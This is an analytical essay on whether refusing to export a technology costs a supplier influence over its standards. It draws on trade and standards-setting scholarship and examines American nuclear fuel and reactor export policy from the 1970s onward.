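# Does Withholding a Technology Forfeit Influence over the Standards That Govern It?

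## The claim and the reasoning behind it

Withholding a technology means refusing to sell, release or use something one could supply, to everyone or only to some buyers. Governments have withheld reactor fuel, encryption software, armed drones and computer chips. Companies have withheld AI models from certain customers, and groups of scientists have stopped their own experiments. The usual motive is fear that the buyer may misuse the technology, lose control of it or pass it on to someone more dangerous.

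Critics of withholding a technology rarely deny that it is dangerous, but they doubt that refusing to sell it reduces the danger. They argue that if we don't sell it, a rival will, and the rival will then write the rules. People have made this argument about weapons, reactors and software, and it is now a common case for selling an "American AI stack" of chips, cloud services and models abroad. The argument appeals to anyone with something to sell, so it needs careful checking, but that appeal is not evidence that it is false.

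The word "rules" in that reply is broad. A standard is a shared rule for a technology. It may be a technical specification (the format in which two phones exchange data), a safety requirement (the strength of earthquake a reactor must survive) or a limit on use (no resale, no weapons work). A supplier can lose influence over one kind of standard and keep it over another.

### Four links

Taken apart, the claim is a chain.

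1. Influence over a technology's rules comes from supplying it.
2. When one supplier withholds, a substitute supplier fills the gap. A substitute supplier is a rival able to sell the buyer something close enough to what the first supplier refused.
3. The substitute supplier's rules are weaker.
4. Lock-in then keeps the buyer where it is. Lock-in is the cost of switching that holds a buyer to its first supplier and to that supplier's rules.

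The claim holds only if all four links in the argument hold. If no rival fills the gap, the refusal works. If the rival insists on the same safeguards, the withholder loses a sale and nobody is less safe. Without lock-in, the withholder can come back in five years and bargain again. And if the withholder's influence never came from supplying the technology, withholding it forfeits nothing. If each link has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the full claim has about a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴). People can easily be more confident than that because each step sounds plausible on its own.

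### Who withholds, and what they hope to influence

States mostly withhold technology through export controls, which are laws requiring a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. Officials can refuse the licence or allow conditional supply, meaning sale only to buyers who accept stated rules on safety, security or use. A state can bind every company on its territory, and it also tends to have other things the buyer wants, such as loans, defence guarantees and entry to its home market.

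A company that refuses a customer binds only itself, and the customer may find another supplier in the same country. In that case, "the rival will write the rules" means something much narrower than it does between states, because the rival may set looser contract terms but is subject to the same laws and regulators.

Developers who pause their own work are in a different position, because they often have no particular buyer to bargain with. A company that trains a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at the time, and keeps it in house has no customer on whom to impose conditions. It might still influence other developers by its example, or give lawmakers time to act, and it mainly risks losing its lead. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are a problem for all of these withholders. A rival that has published one cannot later join an agreement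 to impose conditions, because it can no longer cut off access to the model.

Withholders also differ in what they hope to influence. A withholder may care about the buyer's conduct, such as whether the buyer admits inspectors or keeps the product away from its army. It may care about the text of common rules, which states write into treaties and engineers write in standards bodies, where companies or states agree on technical specifications. Or it may want rivals to build certain safeguards into their own products.

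Leverage is the ability to make a buyer or rival accept a rule by offering something it wants or threatening to withhold it. It works most directly on the buyer's conduct and only indirectly on the text of common rules, since the committee of engineers writing them isn't buying anything. Much confusion comes from treating these two effects as the same. Proof that a supplier lost a customer by refusing a sale doesn't establish that it also lost a vote on the rules.

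### Why supplying might give influence

The economist Albert Hirschman made the classic argument for the first link in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). His main example was Nazi Germany's trade with the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. Hirschman distinguished two ways trade strengthens a state. The "supply effect" is that the state obtains goods it needs, including for war. The "influence effect" is that it gains power over its trading partners, because it can hurt them by stopping the trade. This power is greater the more a partner gains from the trade, and the longer and more painful its adjustment would be if the trade ended.

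Few people noticed the book when it appeared. In *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, written in March 2026, Eichengreen found only one brief summary from that time, in the *American Political Science Review*. He treats the book as the origin of "geoeconomics", the study of how states shape trade to their strategic advantage.

Hirschman's reasoning partly supports critics of withholding, because a state that has never sold a country anything has no trade to interrupt. But a supplier's leverage comes from being able to stop selling, so a supplier that will plainly keep selling whatever the buyer does has no leverage either, however large its sales. People who cite Hirschman in support of export promotion also tend to overlook that Germany's leverage over its neighbours came in large part from *buying* their exports, which they could not easily have sold elsewhere. The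 founding example of influence through trade is therefore partly an example of influence through access to a market.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman examined what people do when a firm or organisation they deal with gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. When leaving is easy, people may not bother to complain. But complaints are effective partly because the people making them might leave.

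He was writing about customers and members, so applying his terms to sellers stretches them slightly. A supplier that refuses a buyer uses exit, and one that sells on conditions uses voice. He noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. If the same is true of suppliers, the most scrupulous one leaves early, and the buyer then deals with those that ask for least. This is probably the best general reason to expect a substitute supplier's rules to be weaker.

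His other observation, that people cannot fully leave some things, points the opposite way. Parents who move a child to a private school still live in a town with bad public schools, so they still have reason to press for better ones. Anyone who withholds a dangerous technology is in much the same position, since an accident or a war will affect them no matter who sold it. They have good reason to keep arguing from outside, though whether anybody listens varies from case to case.

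Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, moved the discussion from pairs of trading partners to networks. Many economic networks have a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. One of their two main examples is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange transfers between them. A state with legal authority over a hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also limit or penalise others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

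A state with a large home market can demand compliance in exchange for entry, and a state that sells something with no substitute can pressure its buyers. Control of a chokepoint reaches further than either of these more familiar kinds of power because it works on third parties. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, some of which may have had no presence in the United States. Those firms complied largely because of the American place in the world's financial network.

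Farrell and Newman also explain why such positions last. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to whoever already has many connections, and a service is worth more to each user when it has more users. Those at the centre learn more, so others connect to them to keep learning. For the resulting lock-in, Farrell and Newman cite the economists W. Brian Arthur (1989) and Paul David (1985). Arthur showed how, when technologies become more attractive as more people adopt them, small early events can decide which of two competitors takes over a market. David's example was the QWERTY keyboard, which typists and manufacturers kept because everyone else had it. A challenger has to offer something better and also persuade many users to move together, which is why rivals with less intrusive products have struggled against Facebook.

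If a withheld technology behaves like this, the worry about rivals is serious, because a few years' absence at the start could decide who sets the standards for decades. But many technologies don't. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure, and they cite oil as a market with no single point of control. Anyone who predicts lock-in ought to specify the switching costs, such as retraining staff, replacing incompatible spare parts, or rewriting software.

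A state also gains little from its position in a network without officials and laws to use it. The United States had the Treasury's sanctions office and new powers passed after September 2001. The European Union's financial regulation was split among many bodies, so it could control SWIFT only when its members agreed unanimously on sanctions, and even then it acted at American urging. American governments never had the domestic institutions to make internet companies cut other countries off, so they used the internet for surveillance but did not block access to it.

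A chokepoint weakens with use. Once a government has exploited a hub, other governments start to examine their own dependence on it, and some will pay to escape it. Farrell and Newman give the example of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In their judgement, the American decision to exclude ZTE from global supply chains appears to have prompted Beijing to seriously reconsider China's reliance on foreign chips. But China had created a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, well before the ZTE decision, so the ban can at most have hastened an existing policy.

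Farrell and Newman do not think escape is inevitable, because states stay in a network until staying does them more harm than good. Following an earlier argument by Drezner, they also think allies threaten a chokepoint more than enemies do. The states that control other important hubs, or have the means to build alternatives, are West European, and so far they have mostly gained from the existing arrangement. If Farrell and Newman are right, a state may lose more influence by refusing a technology to a capable ally than by refusing it to an adversary.

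### The rival account: markets and committees

All of this concerns the power of sellers. Other research traces rules to the markets where products are sold, or to the meetings where engineers draft specifications. If that research is right, the first step of the argument is weak, and a withholder may have much less influence to lose than critics suppose.

Market-access power is influence over a product's rules that comes from controlling entry to a large market, whoever makes the product. The political scientist David Vogel gave the best-known early account of it in *Trading Up* (1995). California has a large market and strict environmental and consumer rules. A manufacturer that wants to sell there has to meet them, and because one production line is often cheaper than two, it builds everything to the Californian rule. California ends up setting the rule for other states. *While “Great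 States” Sleep* (2007), a reply to Drezner in Cato Unbound, credits Vogel with showing that competition among regulators need not weaken rules.

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, extended the idea to the European Union, whose rules on food, chemicals and privacy govern much of world business without any treaty. The shorter version of the argument, Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, is more useful for present purposes because it lists what has to be true before one jurisdiction's rules spread this way. There are five conditions:

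- The market must be large enough that producers cannot afford to abandon it.
- The regulator needs the expertise and the legal power to shut out firms that disobey.
- It must want strict rules, since a firm that meets the strictest rule has usually met the others.
- The rule must fall on something that cannot move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas a tax on financial transactions sends the trading elsewhere.
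- The product must be hard or costly to make in different versions for different places.

The effect can largely disappear when one of its conditions isn't met. The EU's directive on scrapping old vehicles, which limits toxic metals and requires recyclable parts, changed the practices of Korean and Japanese manufacturers, which sold many cars in Europe. It hardly affected American manufacturers, which sold almost none there.

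The regulator doesn't have to make the product for this mechanism to work. Influence runs from buyer to seller, whereas the claim about withholding requires it to run from seller to buyer. Bradford's examples include the privacy settings on an American's Facebook page, and Europe had no Facebook to offer or withhold. Firms that have already paid to meet the strict rule often lobby their own governments to impose it on domestic competitors.

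In *All Politics Is Global*, Drezner likewise traces the rule-making power of the great powers to the size of their internal markets. In a 2007 summary for Cato Unbound, he wrote that a concert of great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective global governance of any issue that crosses borders. At the time he counted two such powers in economic regulation, the United States and the EU. China's economy is much larger now, so a concert would be harder to assemble today.

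When the great powers disagree, Drezner expects rival standards, with each side recruiting allies until one camp is big enough that the rest join it. Bradford instead expects the stricter regulator to prevail without a contest, provided that the five conditions hold, because firms will build to the stricter rule anyway.

Drezner's expectation seems the safer one for dangerous technologies. Governments often buy these technologies through individual contracts, and sellers can tailor the product to each one, so versions tend to differ. When one non-European country sells a drone to another, the drone never enters the European market. Market-access power is strong over goods that must enter a market and over firms that need that market for the rest of their business. Elsewhere, it may give a withholder no influence over standards.

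The other part of the rival account concerns committees. The most important for products are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which together produce 85 percent of international product standards. In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli surveyed businesses in several countries and industries and found that influence in these bodies went to countries whose own standard-setters passed on information in time and presented a single position. Economic power did not explain it. One chapter, *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, adds that ISO and IEC procedures favor those who get involved early, before anyone contests the draft.

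The sharpest evidence comes from Büthe and Mattli's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), which reports that American interests tend to prevail in private rule-making for finance, while European interests tend to prevail in rule-making for products. The size of the American economy can't explain both results. Büthe and Mattli argue that American institutions pull domestic interests together in finance but not for products, and that the reverse is true in Europe. A country could therefore sell a technology everywhere and still lose the argument over its specification because its firms arrived late and contradicted each other.

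More recent figures fit this picture. Galante and Feldman (2025), in *Technical Standards*, report that China gained 233 leadership positions at ISO between 2013 and 2023 while the United States lost 139. They blame American neglect. Washington left the work to companies and volunteers, while Beijing coordinated its ministries, sent engineers from state firms with agreed proposals and signed more than 100 bilateral standards agreements. Refusal to export has no part in their explanation. (A count of chairs is also a crude measure of influence. It shows who was in the room and not whose text survived.)

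Galante and Feldman argue that Chinese standards create lock-in, because countries that adopt them become more likely to buy Chinese equipment and route their data through Chinese platforms. People who warn against withholding usually describe the opposite order, in which sales lead countries to adopt the seller's standards. Both may happen, and each may reinforce the other, but they call for different remedies. If standards lead to sales, a country worried about its influence should send more engineers to standards meetings before it relaxes any export control.

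The work on markets and committees doesn't refute the claim, because it deals mostly with technical specifications and safety rules for ordinary goods. Limits on use matter most for weapons and anything that resembles a weapon. Markets and engineering committees are unlikely to impose those limits, and the supplier's contract may be the only way to do so.

### An illustration in numbers

An invented example helps to show how much a supplier can ask for and what changes the amount. Suppose that a buyer values the supplier's product at 100 and the rival's at 60, prices included, so that these figures are what the buyer has left after paying. The supplier attaches conditions, say inspections and a ban on resale, which cost the buyer some amount *c* in money, trouble and pride. The buyer accepts as long as 100 − *c* is at least 60. The conditions can therefore cost it up to 40. In general:

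limit on conditions = value of the supplier's product − value of the buyer's best alternative

Suppose the supplier now refuses to sell for some years, and the rival takes the orders, learns from them and improves its product until the buyer values it at 85. When the supplier returns, the buyer will accept conditions that cost it no more than 15, less than half of what it would have accepted before.

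Suppose instead that both suppliers impose the same conditions. The rival's offer is then worth 60 − *c* to the buyer, which is always less than 100 − *c*. The buyer's only other alternative is to go without, worth 0, so the limit rises to 100. A supplier cartel is a group of suppliers who agree to impose the same conditions or refusals, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does for nuclear exports. Suppliers form one to raise this limit. Partial agreement also raises it. If the rival's own conditions reduce the value of its offer by only 20, that offer is worth 40 and the supplier's limit is 60.

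Lock-in is represented as a switching cost. If changing suppliers costs the buyer 10, a supplier that already has the buyer can ask for 50, because leaving would bring the buyer only 60 − 10. A supplier trying to win the buyer back from the improved rival can ask for only 5.

| Situation | Buyer's best alternative | Most the conditions can cost the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Rival worth 60, no conditions | Buy from the rival: 60 | 40 |
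| Rival worth 60, with conditions costing 20 | Buy from the rival: 40 | 60 |
| Both suppliers impose the same conditions | Go without: 0 | 100 |
| Rival has improved to 85 | Buy from the rival: 85 | 15 |
| Rival has improved to 85, and switching back costs 10 | Stay with the rival: 85, and save the 10 | 5 |

The supplier could not have had great influence if an equally good substitute was already available. If the rival had started at 95, it would have filled the gap at once, but the supplier would have had leverage of only 5 to forfeit. If the rival had started at 10, the supplier would have had leverage of 90, and a refusal would have left the buyer with almost nothing. The claim is strongest when the rival starts out mediocre and the refusal itself funds its improvement.

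The effect of the refusal therefore depends on why the rival improved. Suppose the rival would have climbed to 80 anyway because of its home market and its government's subsidies. Then the supplier's limit would have fallen to 20 even if it had never refused an order, and the refusal accounts for a loss of 5, not 25. Comparing leverage before and after the refusal would wrongly attribute the whole drop to it.

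There is also no need to mourn every lost point. The limit measures what conditions cost the buyer, which may have little to do with the good they do. An inspection that costs the buyer 10 might prevent a disaster. A supplier whose limit has fallen from 40 to 15 can still insist on that inspection, and it has lost only the ability to demand things it may not have needed. (These are ceilings in any case. A proud government may reject a condition that costs it little, and a supplier desperate for the order will ask for less than it could get.)

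### The threat and its execution

In the example, a threat that works gives the supplier the sale and up to 40 worth of conditions, while the rival receives no order and learns nothing. If the buyer refuses the conditions and the supplier carries out the threat, the buyer drops to 60, but the supplier loses both the sale and its conditions, and the rival gains a customer. The supplier can repeat a successful threat whenever the contract comes up for renewal or the buyer needs spare parts, but it can carry out the threat only once unless it resumes selling. So in a single encounter, making the threat is normally worth more to the supplier than carrying it out. This is the sound core of the case against withholding, because a supplier that leaves outright gives up a threat it could have kept using.

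But the buyer must believe the threat to withhold, and it will not believe a company that would go bankrupt without the order. Governments find it easier to be credible, partly because someone else loses the sales. Sometimes a supplier has to refuse one buyer so that later buyers take its conditions seriously. The benefit then appears in how those later buyers behave, so a study of only the refused buyer would miss it.

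A threat to cut off access can also provoke threats of retaliation and may encourage the target to seek alternatives, even if nobody carries it out. During the crisis over Ukraine in 2014 and 2015, Western politicians talked of cutting Russia off from SWIFT, and the Russian prime minister threatened unlimited retaliation in response. President Putin said in October 2014 that sanctions were pushing more countries to set up alternative payment systems, and that "our American friends are quite simply cutting the branch they are sitting on". Farrell and Newman suggest that such threats may help to explain Russia's reported interest in a payment system without a central authority. Neither Putin's remarks nor this reported interest amounts to a working substitute for SWIFT.

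Some suppliers that withhold a technology are not bargaining. If no inspection or promise could make a sale safe enough, the supplier refuses in order to keep the technology from the buyer permanently, or for as long as possible. The supplier loses influence over the buyer, and it makes sense to weigh that loss against the harm that the delay prevents. The loss of influence alone does not show that the refusal was a mistake.

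### Four questions for any case

Whether a rival filled the gap depends on whether the buyer obtained something close enough to what it had wanted, in what quantity and how soon. A prototype or a press release about a rival programme doesn't settle this. If a substitute takes ten years to arrive, the refusal was effective for those ten years.

A rival's rules can look stricter or weaker on paper than they are in practice. Drezner's phrase "sham standards", which Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007) takes up, describes international rules so loose and ambiguous that they have no real effect. A rival may sign the same document as everyone else and never send an inspector. Another may have no published policy but quietly turn down the worst customers because it, too, fears the consequences. Whether the rival's rules were weaker also depends on what the withholder would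 actually have imposed and enforced, rather than on its ideal conditions.

Whether the withholding caused the loss is the hardest of the four questions to answer, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the rival's investment plans or the buyer's search for independence began before the refusal, the refusal can't have started them, though it may have sped them up. If the supplier also lost ground in neighbouring technologies that nobody withheld, the likelier causes are price, subsidy or poor attendance at the standards body.

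Those who withhold a technology may still have other influence over its rules. A state that refuses to export may control entry to a market the rival needs, own a hub in a network the buyer uses, or command a majority in a treaty negotiation. A company may hold patents that every compatible product requires. Developers who pause may have only their expertise and reputation, but those can matter a great deal to a regulator who must write a rule and has nobody else to ask. The remaining influence has to fit the rule at stake, however, since control over a consumer market, for example, won't get an inspector into a foreign army's hangar.

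## American nuclear fuel and reactors after 1974

Nuclear fuel is a good first test because the United States once had almost no rivals as a supplier. In the early 1970s it enriched nearly all the uranium used by power reactors outside the communist countries, and American companies won most of the orders for exported reactors. By 1980 the United States had lost its near-monopoly. Two presidents and Congress had meanwhile tightened the conditions on American nuclear sales, and industry officials complained about the restrictions and the resulting delays. Their complaints had some basis, but much of the damage came before the restrictions and had more ordinary causes.

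### Fuel with conditions attached

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and raising the share is called enrichment. The machines that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, usually to around 90 percent. Used reactor fuel contains plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can chemically separate for use in a bomb. American officials estimated in the 1970s that a bomb took about 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 10 of plutonium. People who try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons therefore worry more about enrichment and reprocessing plants than about reactors.

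The US government owned three enrichment plants, built to supply its weapons programme. After President Eisenhower proposed the Atoms for Peace programme in 1953, it began to supply civilian reactors and fuel to countries that signed an "agreement for cooperation". These agreements made supply conditional on standards that limited how the buyer used what it received. The buyer promised not to use the material in explosives or pass it on without permission. It accepted safeguards, meaning accounts of its nuclear material and inspections to check them. American inspectors carried these out at first, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gradually took over from 1963. The buyer also needed American consent to reprocess the fuel. If it broke the terms, the US could demand the material back.

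The United States sold nuclear fuel on conditions but withheld the technology for making it. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that works against the spread of nuclear arms, the United States has never transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a country without nuclear weapons. The two policies depended on each other, because a country had good reason to build its own enrichment plant unless it could count on cheap American fuel.

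### How the monopoly ended

In *Evaluation Of Selected Features Of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law And Policy* (1980), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, traced the decline, starting with the enrichment contracts. Under the original terms, the United States agreed to do all the enrichment a particular reactor needed for up to 30 years, and the customer could ask for more with 180 days' notice. In late 1972 the government stopped offering long-term contracts. When it resumed in September 1973, a customer had to sign eight years before the first delivery, commit to fixed quantities for ten years, pay for them even if it didn't take them, and put down money in advance.

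Officials wanted firmer forecasts of demand. They also hoped to create a private enrichment industry, and a private company could operate on these terms. Non-proliferation played no part in the decision, and American utilities got the same contract. But foreign customers learned that their main supplier could rewrite the terms on its own.

The Arab oil embargo began around the same time, and utilities everywhere rushed to order reactors and fuel. By July 1974 the government had committed all of its plants' enrichment capacity. It stopped taking orders in August and did not resume until July 1978, so for almost four years a foreign utility planning a reactor could not sign a new American contract to fuel it.

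India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor and a reprocessing plant that the IAEA did not inspect. The test convinced many in Washington that promises and inspections weren't enough. Even customers with contracts were soon affected, because every shipment needed an export licence. In 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and worked much more slowly than its predecessor. It had to agree procedures with other agencies and was handling a subject that now alarmed Congress.

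In April 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing at home and urged other governments to do the same. He also reaffirmed the ban on exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants. Countries such as West Germany and Japan, which had little uranium and were counting on plutonium as a future fuel, saw this as a threat to their energy supply. In March 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities if they wanted American exports. The act also told the president to renegotiate existing agreements, but most partners were reluctant.

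In response, customers asked for and got new American enrichment contracts that let them cancel at no charge if the United States added any further export conditions by law. By agreeing to this, the United States gave up a good part of its leverage.

By then foreign buyers had other suppliers to turn to. France, West Germany, Sweden and Britain had signed enrichment contracts with the Soviet Union in the early 1970s. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands formed the Urenco consortium in 1971, and France led another, Eurodif, from 1973. GAO set out their capacity and plans in separative work units (SWU), which measure how much enrichment a plant can do. A large reactor needs somewhat more than 100,000 SWU a year.

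| Supplier | Owners | Yearly capacity or sales around 1980 | Plans at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal government | About 26 million SWU of capacity | Authority to reach 36 million |
| Soviet Union | The state | 3 to 4 million on offer to the West | Undisclosed |
| Eurodif | France, Spain, Belgium, Italy and Iran | 2.2 million of capacity | 10.8 million by 1982 |
| Urenco | Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands | 0.5 million of sales | Up to 10 million by 1990 if demand allowed |

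The new foreign enrichment suppliers were still small, but if they built the plants they planned, foreign plants could meet all the foreign demand under American contract by the mid-1980s. GAO concluded that using enrichment as leverage had become "an outdated and unrealistic idea".

The American government stopped taking new enrichment orders because it expected a shortage, but the shortage never came. In December 1975 officials forecast that customers would want 37.2 million SWU of American enrichment in 1985. By June 1980 the forecast for 1985 had fallen to 22 million, and the American plants were running at about 40 percent of capacity. The government also faced new competitors after turning customers away.

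### What the conditions cost

A companion report, GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980), covered reactors as well as fuel. American companies won 86 percent of the non-communist world's reactor exports in 1970–73 and less than 50 percent in 1974–79. The American share of the fuel market fell more slowly. In 1979 the United States still had contracts for about 71 percent of foreign enrichment needs, and officials expected that share to fall to 43 percent by 1990. Lock-in through long contracts probably explains the difference. A utility that had signed for 30 years of American enrichment kept buying from the United States, and following its rules, long after others had begun to buy elsewhere.

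The 1978 Act can't be the main cause of the fall in reactor exports, because it was in force for less than two of the six years in which the American share dropped below half. GAO found little evidence that the Act had caused any lost sales. It pointed to foreign manufacturers that had first taken over their home markets and then competed hard abroad. Some had bought their technology from American companies. People who warn against withholding technology seldom mention that these American sales created part of the competition.

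But "little evidence" is weaker than it sounds, because there were few sales to lose. Forecasts of nuclear power had been falling since 1973, so orders were scarce everywhere. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), GAO still could not separate the Act's effect from those of price, finance and reactor type. Buyers, industry representatives and American officials all told it that the wider non-proliferation policy had influenced some decisions to buy elsewhere. GAO itself thought American companies were at "some disadvantage", mostly because importers feared how the rules might affect them.

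The clearest losses were in Brazil and Iran, where American companies failed to win reactor orders between 1975 and 1977. GAO concluded that American policy had played a part, including the refusal to export enrichment technology and the control over reprocessing of American fuel. West Germany offered Brazil what Washington withheld, agreeing in 1975 to help build six to eight reactors, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. Critics of withholding can cite this deal as a case in which the United States refused to export a technology and another supplier agreed to provide it with weaker limits on its use.

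Brazil received much less than the contract promised. The first of the German reactors, Angra 2, did not start up until 2000. In Iran, the 1979 revolution halted the foreign projects. When a buyer signs with a rival supplier, the country withholding the technology has lost an order, but in Brazil and Iran the contracts did not reliably predict what the rival would deliver.

Closing the order books probably did more harm than any non-proliferation rule. The closure applied to every new customer, however well behaved, and began just after orders had soared. But it couldn't have caused the creation of Urenco or Eurodif, which both existed before August 1974. European governments already disliked depending on a single supplier, and the oil embargo gave them another reason to avoid it. The suspension gave the consortia four years of customers who could not buy from the United States. It is good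 evidence that buyers go elsewhere when they can't get supply, but very weak evidence of how they react to conditions, because the United States was refusing orders for lack of capacity and would have done so without any conditions.

GAO also saw benefits in the competition. With several suppliers, a country could no longer plausibly claim that it needed its own enrichment plant to be sure of fuel. A plant owned jointly by several governments is also harder for one of them to misuse. That reasoning is sound but incomplete, because Urenco, the substitute supplier, also showed the risk. A. Q. Khan, an engineer who worked for a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan in the mid-1970s, and Pakistan built its bomb programme on them. Urenco's security was lax, though its rules on selling fuel were not obviously so.

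### A cartel of suppliers

The United States helped create the main international rules for nuclear exports while its market share was falling, which suggests that its influence didn't come only from market share. It began talks among the main exporters in 1974, after the Indian test, and they published common guidelines in February 1978. The group became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and now has 48 members. Its guidelines limit how exports are used and require safeguards, but they aren't legally binding.

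*Nuclear proliferation. II. Monopoly or cartel*, an article from the 1970s, described the problem the group was meant to solve. Exporters were undercutting each other's safeguards to win orders. The article argued that monopoly had never been an option, even for the United States, so suppliers who feared the consequences would have to cooperate.

France was the hardest country to bring into the group. Documents published by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, show that Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, promised the French foreign minister that the group would act only by consensus, so that France could join without fear of pressure from the others. Kissinger was warned in a message that news of the German deal with Brazil made it urgent to start the talks. When Canada and France argued over whether to demand safeguards on all of a buyer's facilities, the Americans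 stayed out of the argument to avoid isolating the French.

The 1978 guidelines were weaker than American law because the members had to agree on them, and members still made sales that Washington opposed. Sarkar (2018), in *Whack-A-Mole*, judges that Presidents Ford and Carter only partly succeeded in curbing French and West German exports. In 1978 France withdrew from a plan to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, but West Germany kept its contract with Brazil.

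The later record is better for Washington. In 1992 the group adopted the rule that Canada and France had argued about, which limits exports of reactors and fuel to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The United States had put the same condition into its own law in 1978. In 2011 the group tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology. A buyer now also needs an Additional Protocol, which lets IAEA inspectors visit more places at short notice and look for undeclared activities. The guidelines allow a regional inspection system instead, which suits Argentina and Brazil. The Arms Control Association credits American pressure for the change. By then American companies had a small share of the reactor market, and within two years the country's role as a supplier of enrichment would end.

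So a supplier can lose most of its sales and still win arguments over the rules. The United States had other things to offer or withhold. Amendments to its foreign aid law in 1975 and 1976 threatened to cut off aid to countries that supplied or received reprocessing technology, or enrichment technology without safeguards, and on that basis the government announced in 1979 that it would phase out military and economic aid to Pakistan. The United States also protected several of the countries it was pressing. But American fuel contracts still covered most of the foreign market when the exporters negotiated the first guidelines, so some of the influence may have come from sales.

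Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, gives the fullest argument that cartels like this one explain why so few countries have the bomb. In this theory, suppliers want market share above all. When many of them compete without a cartel, buyers can play them off against each other and get better prices, better products and looser terms of use. Even a buyer that talks to only one supplier benefits, because the supplier knows about the others. Gheorghe illustrates the buyer's options with the formula for combinations: a buyer who wants *r* bidders from *n* suppliers can choose them in

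n! / (r! (n − r)!)

ways. With ten suppliers and four bidders, that makes 210 possible contests. The number is a little misleading as a measure of bargaining strength, since the buyer's position depends on its best alternative offer and not on how many it could arrange. But more suppliers do make a good alternative likelier.

In Gheorghe's account, great powers act as "thwarters" that try to limit what suppliers sell and attach safeguards to the rest. They are most successful when one power dominates the world and least successful when there are several, and hostility between them makes cooperation harder. Gheorghe compared three periods and studied India, South Korea and Romania in detail. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union were mostly too hostile to cooperate. Two did so between 1975 and 1990, after relations had improved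 and the exporters had organised. From 1991 to 2014, one state acquired them and one gave them up.

The pattern fits Gheorghe's argument, but it also fits other explanations. Early (2020), reviewing the article, thinks the growth of treaties and norms explains the trend more simply. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most countries renounced nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970, and other agreements followed. Early adds that suppliers learned from experience. They didn't fully understand in the 1950s what was safe to share, and India's 1974 nuclear test made the risks clearer. If that is right, suppliers are unlikely to become as careless again, even when great powers are rivals. Gheorghe instead expects more transfers and more proliferation as the world moves away from American dominance. Early notes that it will take 10 to 20 years to see who is right.

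In both accounts, a country can restrain the others without being the biggest seller, and this matters more for the claim about withholding than the dispute does. Gheorghe's version does support the critics on one point, that competition weakens suppliers' conditions in a market without a cartel.

### The market after the Cold War

American reactor exports never recovered. In *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace*, Miller and Volpe (2022) counted 33 exported reactors whose construction had begun since 2000. The United States supplied 4 of them, while Russia and China together supplied 19. The last American role in commercial enrichment ended in 2013, and Westinghouse, once the leading reactor company, filed for bankruptcy in 2017. In 2018, Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, had contracts for 22 reactors in nine countries.

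Miller and Volpe explain this by motive and capacity. During the Cold War, both superpowers used nuclear exports to court allies. After 1991 the United States had no equal to compete with and so less reason to do this, whereas Russia wanted influence and couldn't safely seek it by military means. Capacity matters because reactors take decades and enormous sums to build, so exporters need steady government support. Autocrats can shield their nuclear industries from domestic opponents, which democratic leaders often can't do. Miller and Volpe tested the argument by comparing American and Soviet or Russian export policy over time. The American industry declined from the 1970s despite presidents who wanted to help it. The Soviet industry stayed stable until the late 1980s, when the Chernobyl accident coincided with political liberalisation, and it revived when Russia turned autocratic again.

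A comparison of two countries can't establish much about regimes in general, and democracies such as France and South Korea supplied some of the remaining 10 reactors. But it does suggest that non-proliferation conditions were not the main reason for the American decline. Russia lent Belarus $10 billion to build its first nuclear plant, and a rival that will finance a whole project doesn't need to win the customer by asking for fewer inspections.

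The Belarusian plant also illustrates the political kind of "influence" that much of this literature means by the word. It stands near the Lithuanian border, and Russia increased its military presence at a new base nearby, supplied air defences and trained local forces to protect it. These are large political gains, but they are not influence over safety requirements or export rules. It is reasonable to worry about Rosatom's orders without believing that Russia now writes the standards.

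Exporting reactors appears less likely to spread nuclear weapons than many feared in the 1970s. Victor Gilinsky, an American nuclear regulator of that period, warned that energy programmes offered the quickest, cheapest and least risky route to a bomb. Using statistics on many countries and historical cases, Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that countries with energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than countries without them. An energy programme gives a country skills useful for building weapons, but it also draws inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect. The country also has more to lose, since sanctions could leave its reactors without fuel.

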